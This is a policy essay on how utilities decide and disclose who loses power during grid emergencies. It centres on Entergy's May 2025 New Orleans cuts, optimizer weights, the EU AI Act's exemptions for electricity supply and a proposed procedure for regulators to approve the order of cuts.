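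Each year Entergy ranks its feeders by how critical their customers are to public safety. Its distribution center normally cuts the least critical first, using software that rotates the outages. Staff could not use the software this time, partly because MISO had named only "the Slidell and New Orleans areas", and Slidell is in Cleco's territory. They chose feeders by hand and spared priority customers, but had cut only 75 MW after six minutes.

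Transmission operators in Jackson, Mississippi, then took over and opened breakers on high-voltage lines, which can cut off many feeders at once. They chose lines based on how much a cut would relieve the overloaded line, how many megawatts each line carried, and whether opening it would cause trouble elsewhere. None of these criteria concerned who the customers were. Some health centers lost power, and so did a few sewer pumping stations, according to the Sewerage and Water Board of New Orleans' *SWBNO response to the Entergy Power Outage* (2025).

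At the June hearing, Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan asked whether AI had played any role and worried that such systems "might not have the empathy" to decide where outages occur. Todd Hillman of MISO replied that MISO runs computer simulations but trained people make the decisions. On 25 May, those people were in effect solving the same problem an optimizer would, with every customer weighted equally.

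Software might have done better, because it could have compared many combinations of cuts in those minutes while keeping critical feeders off limits. But it would have needed the right model of the grid. Entergy's model, which simplifies the neighboring networks, predicted that rerouting power would solve the problem without any cuts. MISO had agreed with that plan until the afternoon, when its fuller model showed that rerouting would fail. Software running on Entergy's model might have cut no one's power and left the line at risk.

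Automation had already gone wrong in New Orleans once, during the freeze of February 2021. Entergy cut 105 MW in the city when MISO had required 26 MW, according to the New Orleans City Council. The Lens' *'Seething and bewildered'* (2021) reported that officials told the council such orders go into an automated program, but that the utility's chief executive could not explain the excess. Entergy first put the cut at 81 MW and corrected the figure by letter about three weeks after the outage.

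### Five things a utility could disclose

Before a hearing on the 2025 outage, council vice president Helena Moreno asked, "How was it determined who was going to get their power cut?" (Audacy, *Local and state leaders demand answers today about Memorial Day weekend blackouts*). A full answer has five parts, and current rules cover some better than others.

| Information | Current rules and practice |
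|---|---|
| Criteria for the order | California law requires the regulator to adopt a plan, and its exempt categories are public. The British government publishes its emergency code. |
| A customer's own status | SCE prints the outage group on the bill, and National Grid publishes British blocks by postcode. Texas requires utilities to tell households how to apply for critical care status. |
| Contracts that grant exemption or priority | Standard tariffs are generally public. Individual contracts often are not, and PJM's large-load registry will give the public only totals. |
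| An optimizer's weights | The California and British rules were written for lists and rotating blocks and do not call for publishing weights. |
| A record of who was cut | In 2021 Texas did not require one. Nigerian companies must publish an explanation when Band A supply falls short for two days. In Louisiana, the state commission ordered a review after the event. |

The criteria given to residents should include the exceptions: when operators may abandon the ranking and what they will use instead. Entergy tells customers on its website that it does its best to avoid hospitals, fire stations and water systems, but on 25 May that was true only for the first 75 MW.

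Customers who depend on medical equipment at home have the most reason to know their own status. They need to know their outage group, whether their circuit has an underfrequency relay, and whether it is protected only because it also serves a hospital. Utilities move customers between circuits, so they must keep this information current.

The public mostly needs to know the totals for interruptible-power contracts. Before the New Orleans outage, a table of interruptible megawatts by notice period would have shown that much of this load required too much notice to help in a sudden emergency. Regulators could then have asked why the customers who needed that much notice were receiving a discount.

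The weights need to be published because changing one of them can reverse the order in which customers lose power. In the four-feeder example, raising the homes' weight from $3,000 to $21,000, just above the shops' weight, would move 15 MW of cuts from the homes to the shops. A regulator that approved only a promise to "minimize harm" would have allowed either result.

A record of the cuts lets people check the other four. It should compare the megawatts ordered with the megawatts cut and show, for each area, how many customers lost power, for how long, and which critical sites were affected. Entergy's report gives megawatts for each of its companies but does not list the lines Entergy opened or the neighborhoods and critical sites that lost power. Without such records in Texas, researchers had to estimate outages from satellite images and mobile phone data.

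### What secrecy protects

Utilities have good reasons to keep some details private. A map that linked every hospital, military base and gas compressor to its feeder would help anyone planning an attack. News of a broken power plant can also move prices. The day before the New Orleans cuts, wholesale power in the area reached $1,000 per megawatt-hour, and a trader who knew which plants were down could have profited.

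The commercial reason for withholding information about plant outages weakens with time. Larry Hand, representing Entergy, told the state commissioners that such information can be sensitive in real time but is easier to share afterwards. During the event, MISO would not name the plants even to the commissioners, although one of them, Eric Skrmetta, said utilities had signed waivers allowing it to do so. According to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *9 Major Questions About The May 25 Load Shedding Event*, federal law requires nuclear plants to report incidents but does not require this of gas plants, so residents could confirm that one nuclear plant had shut down but not which gas plants had.

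The security reason for withholding information lasts longer, but it applies more to maps than to criteria. Weights for each customer class and outage totals for each parish do not show which breaker serves a hospital. Britain publishes National Grid's postcode data even though they do reveal where the protected circuits are.

Totals can still expose a single customer, for example if a district has only one data center. A utility can avoid this by combining districts. Residents also cannot judge from totals whether a particular exemption is deserved. Someone outside the utility, most obviously the regulator, has to see the feeder-level file to judge that.

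### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk under Annex III. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Providers will then have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design their systems for logging and human oversight.

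But the three provisions that would help residents most appear to exempt critical infrastructure, the part of Annex III that includes electricity supply.

| Provision | General duty | Electricity supply |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Public bodies and private providers of public services assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a system | Exempt |
| Article 49 | Providers register the system in an EU database, most of it public | Registration at national level instead |
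| Article 86 | People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role | Exempt |

These exemptions are in the 2024 text and appear to have survived the amendment. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, reports that the Omnibus preserved the impact assessments despite pressure to weaken them, but this does not help people affected by a system that never needed one.

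Residents may have two other ways to get information. Article 26 requires organizations that use Annex III systems to inform people when the system makes or assists decisions about them, and it has no exception for infrastructure. A utility could reply that switching off a feeder is a decision about a circuit rather than about people. The marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that EU data protection law also continues to apply. A household could use that law to ask whether it is on a register of people with medical equipment, but the weight assigned to its feeder is probably not personal data.

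Some load-shedding software may fall outside the Act. The Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, which fits a learned controller better than an ordinary optimizer with fixed weights. A utility might also argue that software that rations power during a shortage is not a safety component, but that argument is weak if a wrong cut could black out a region. In either case, an energy regulator could probably still require an assessment and an explanation under its own rules.

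### Whose agreement is needed

No utility can ask every household before each shortage, so the order of disconnection has to rest on some other kind of agreement. One view is that approval by an accountable regulator is enough. A regulator can compare harms across all customers, which no single customer can do, and voters can replace it or the politicians who appoint it.

Louisiana is a good test of this view. Its state commissioners are elected, and New Orleans is the only US city that regulates its own investor-owned utility in this way, according to Axios (2025). Yet when MISO, which is regulated by FERC, ordered power cuts on 25 May, a single control center chose where to make them in both regulators' territories. Entergy had no plan for this kind of emergency, so neither regulator could have approved one. Approval settles the matter only if the regulator has seen the order of cuts that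 operators will actually use, including the fallback, and has the power to change it. Even then, an elected regulator may neglect a small group, such as people on home oxygen, because most voters are not in it.

Paid acceptance is stronger evidence of consent, since the customer took money in exchange for the risk. Yet in New Orleans, interruptible customers kept their discount and their power, while households with no discount lost power. Skrmetta asked why he was giving industrial customers a lower rate if nobody interrupted them. Those customers had not broken any promise. They had consented only to the terms of their contracts, which entitled them to notice, and nobody gave it. Entergy now plans to call on interruptible customers when it forecasts tight conditions.

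Payment is also poor evidence of consent when the customer has no real alternative. A data center company can usually build elsewhere or buy batteries, but a household that accepts a discount because it cannot pay its bill may have no other choice. Payment can show only the recipient's consent. When a cloud provider agrees to slower computing, the clinic that relies on it has not consented, and neither have the people who live beside a factory that agrees to run its diesel generators.

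Those outsiders might argue that a contract cannot bind them without a hearing. Strictly, a data center's firm contract does not bind the center's neighbors, because it imposes no duties on them. But it can still cause them to lose electricity, as it did in the four-feeder example.

Giving communities a right to a hearing on every contract would make it almost impossible to connect anyone, since even a new house adds to demand in a shortage. There is a stronger case for a right to be heard on the general rules and on very large connections, without a veto.

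A hearing also has to reach the right people. Most witnesses at California's first hearings argued for their own businesses. Large power users helped write South Africa's code, while hospital doctors had to go to court. In May 2026 Louisiana's commission held a public conference on *Nonbinding Guidelines Related to Large Load Customers* (2026). The speakers included representatives of Entergy and of an energy users' group, and two people from the consumer advocacy group Alliance for Affordable Energy, but nobody from a hospital or a disability organization.

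Existing customers also object that they should be able to rely on the terms they signed. A factory that planned its production around four hours' notice has a fair claim not to lose that notice suddenly. PJM made a similar argument for sparing data centers that connected before its cutoff date. This argument justifies making changes gradually, but it doesn't entitle customers to a permanent place in the order of power cuts. California, for example, stopped generally sparing high-voltage customers in 2001, after their numbers had grown.

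Households also rely on their terms of service, and a new customer can make their power less reliable even if those terms stay the same. Suppose a utility has 1,000 MW of firm demand and only 950 MW of supply during a shortage, so it must cut 5% of demand. If a 100 MW data center joins with firm service and brings no new supply, the utility must cut 150 MW out of 1,100, or 13.6%. Anyone who defends the data center's contract because its owner relied on it has to explain why the households' expectations count for less.

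### A procedure for adopting or changing an order

Under a workable procedure, the regulator would approve the default order in which customers lose power, and customers who volunteer to lose it first would have paid contracts. Everyone else would get a hearing, and existing customers would get time to adjust. Most of these steps have at least a partial precedent.

| Step | Precedent | Proposal |
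|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish the draft criteria, class weights, fixed limits, rule for ties and fallback for sudden emergencies | California and Britain publish criteria | Weights, ties and fallback |
| 2. Run the old and new orders on the same shortages and publish who loses power | EU impact assessments for some other high-risk AI | Applying this to load shedding |
| 3. Tell customers their status | SCE's bills; British postcode data | A letter to anyone the change would move forward in the order |
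| 4. Take comments and hold a hearing | California's hearings; Louisiana's 2026 conference | Funded representation for people who depend on medical equipment |
| 5. Have the regulator approve the order and give reasons | California's published decisions | Approval of a numbered software version, with weights and limits locked |
| 6. Phase in changes for existing contracts | Texas applies its new curtailment duty only to later connections | A fixed end date, and compensation for any paid-for protection that ends early |
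| 7. Test the order before relying on it | Entergy's two load-shedding drills a year | A trial period in which the optimizer only advises operators |
| 8. Publish a record after every use | Reports by SPP and Entergy on their 2025 cuts | A legal deadline and a standard list of contents |
| 9. Review the order every year | The California Public Utilities Commission has utilities file and revise their plans annually | Repeating step 2 with current data |

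The second step would show residents the most. The utility should include at least one slow shortage, one sudden loss of generation and one overloaded line, because each can cut power to different people. A replay of 25 May 2025 would be a demanding test. The optimizer would get nine minutes and a vague order, and would run first on Entergy's model of the grid and then on MISO's. If the two models led to different cuts, the utility would have to decide in advance which one operators should follow.

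Entergy has asked MISO to name specific substations in future orders and to supply their load shift factors, which measure how much a cut at each one relieves the overloaded line. An optimizer needs the same factors. With them, the utility could list in advance the critical sites each high-voltage breaker would cut off, for use when there is no time to go feeder by feeder.

Locking the weights in step 5 would prevent a routine update of outage-cost data from changing who loses power. But a utility may have to correct a dangerous mistake at once, such as a gas compressor missing from the critical-load list. It could make the correction first and tell the regulator the same day, and the change would expire after 60 days unless the regulator approved it.

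The deadline in step 8 should allow for corrections. SPP (2025) published a full report on its April 2025 cuts in northwest Louisiana after about ten weeks, and Entergy took until August to report on the May cuts. A utility could publish provisional totals within a week and the complete record within 90 days. After the 2021 outage, the New Orleans City Council (2021) had its own advisers investigate, and regulators should keep that option for when the megawatts cut differ widely from the megawatts ordered. Step 8 does not depend on an optimizer, so regulators could require it now for the lists and relays that utilities already use.
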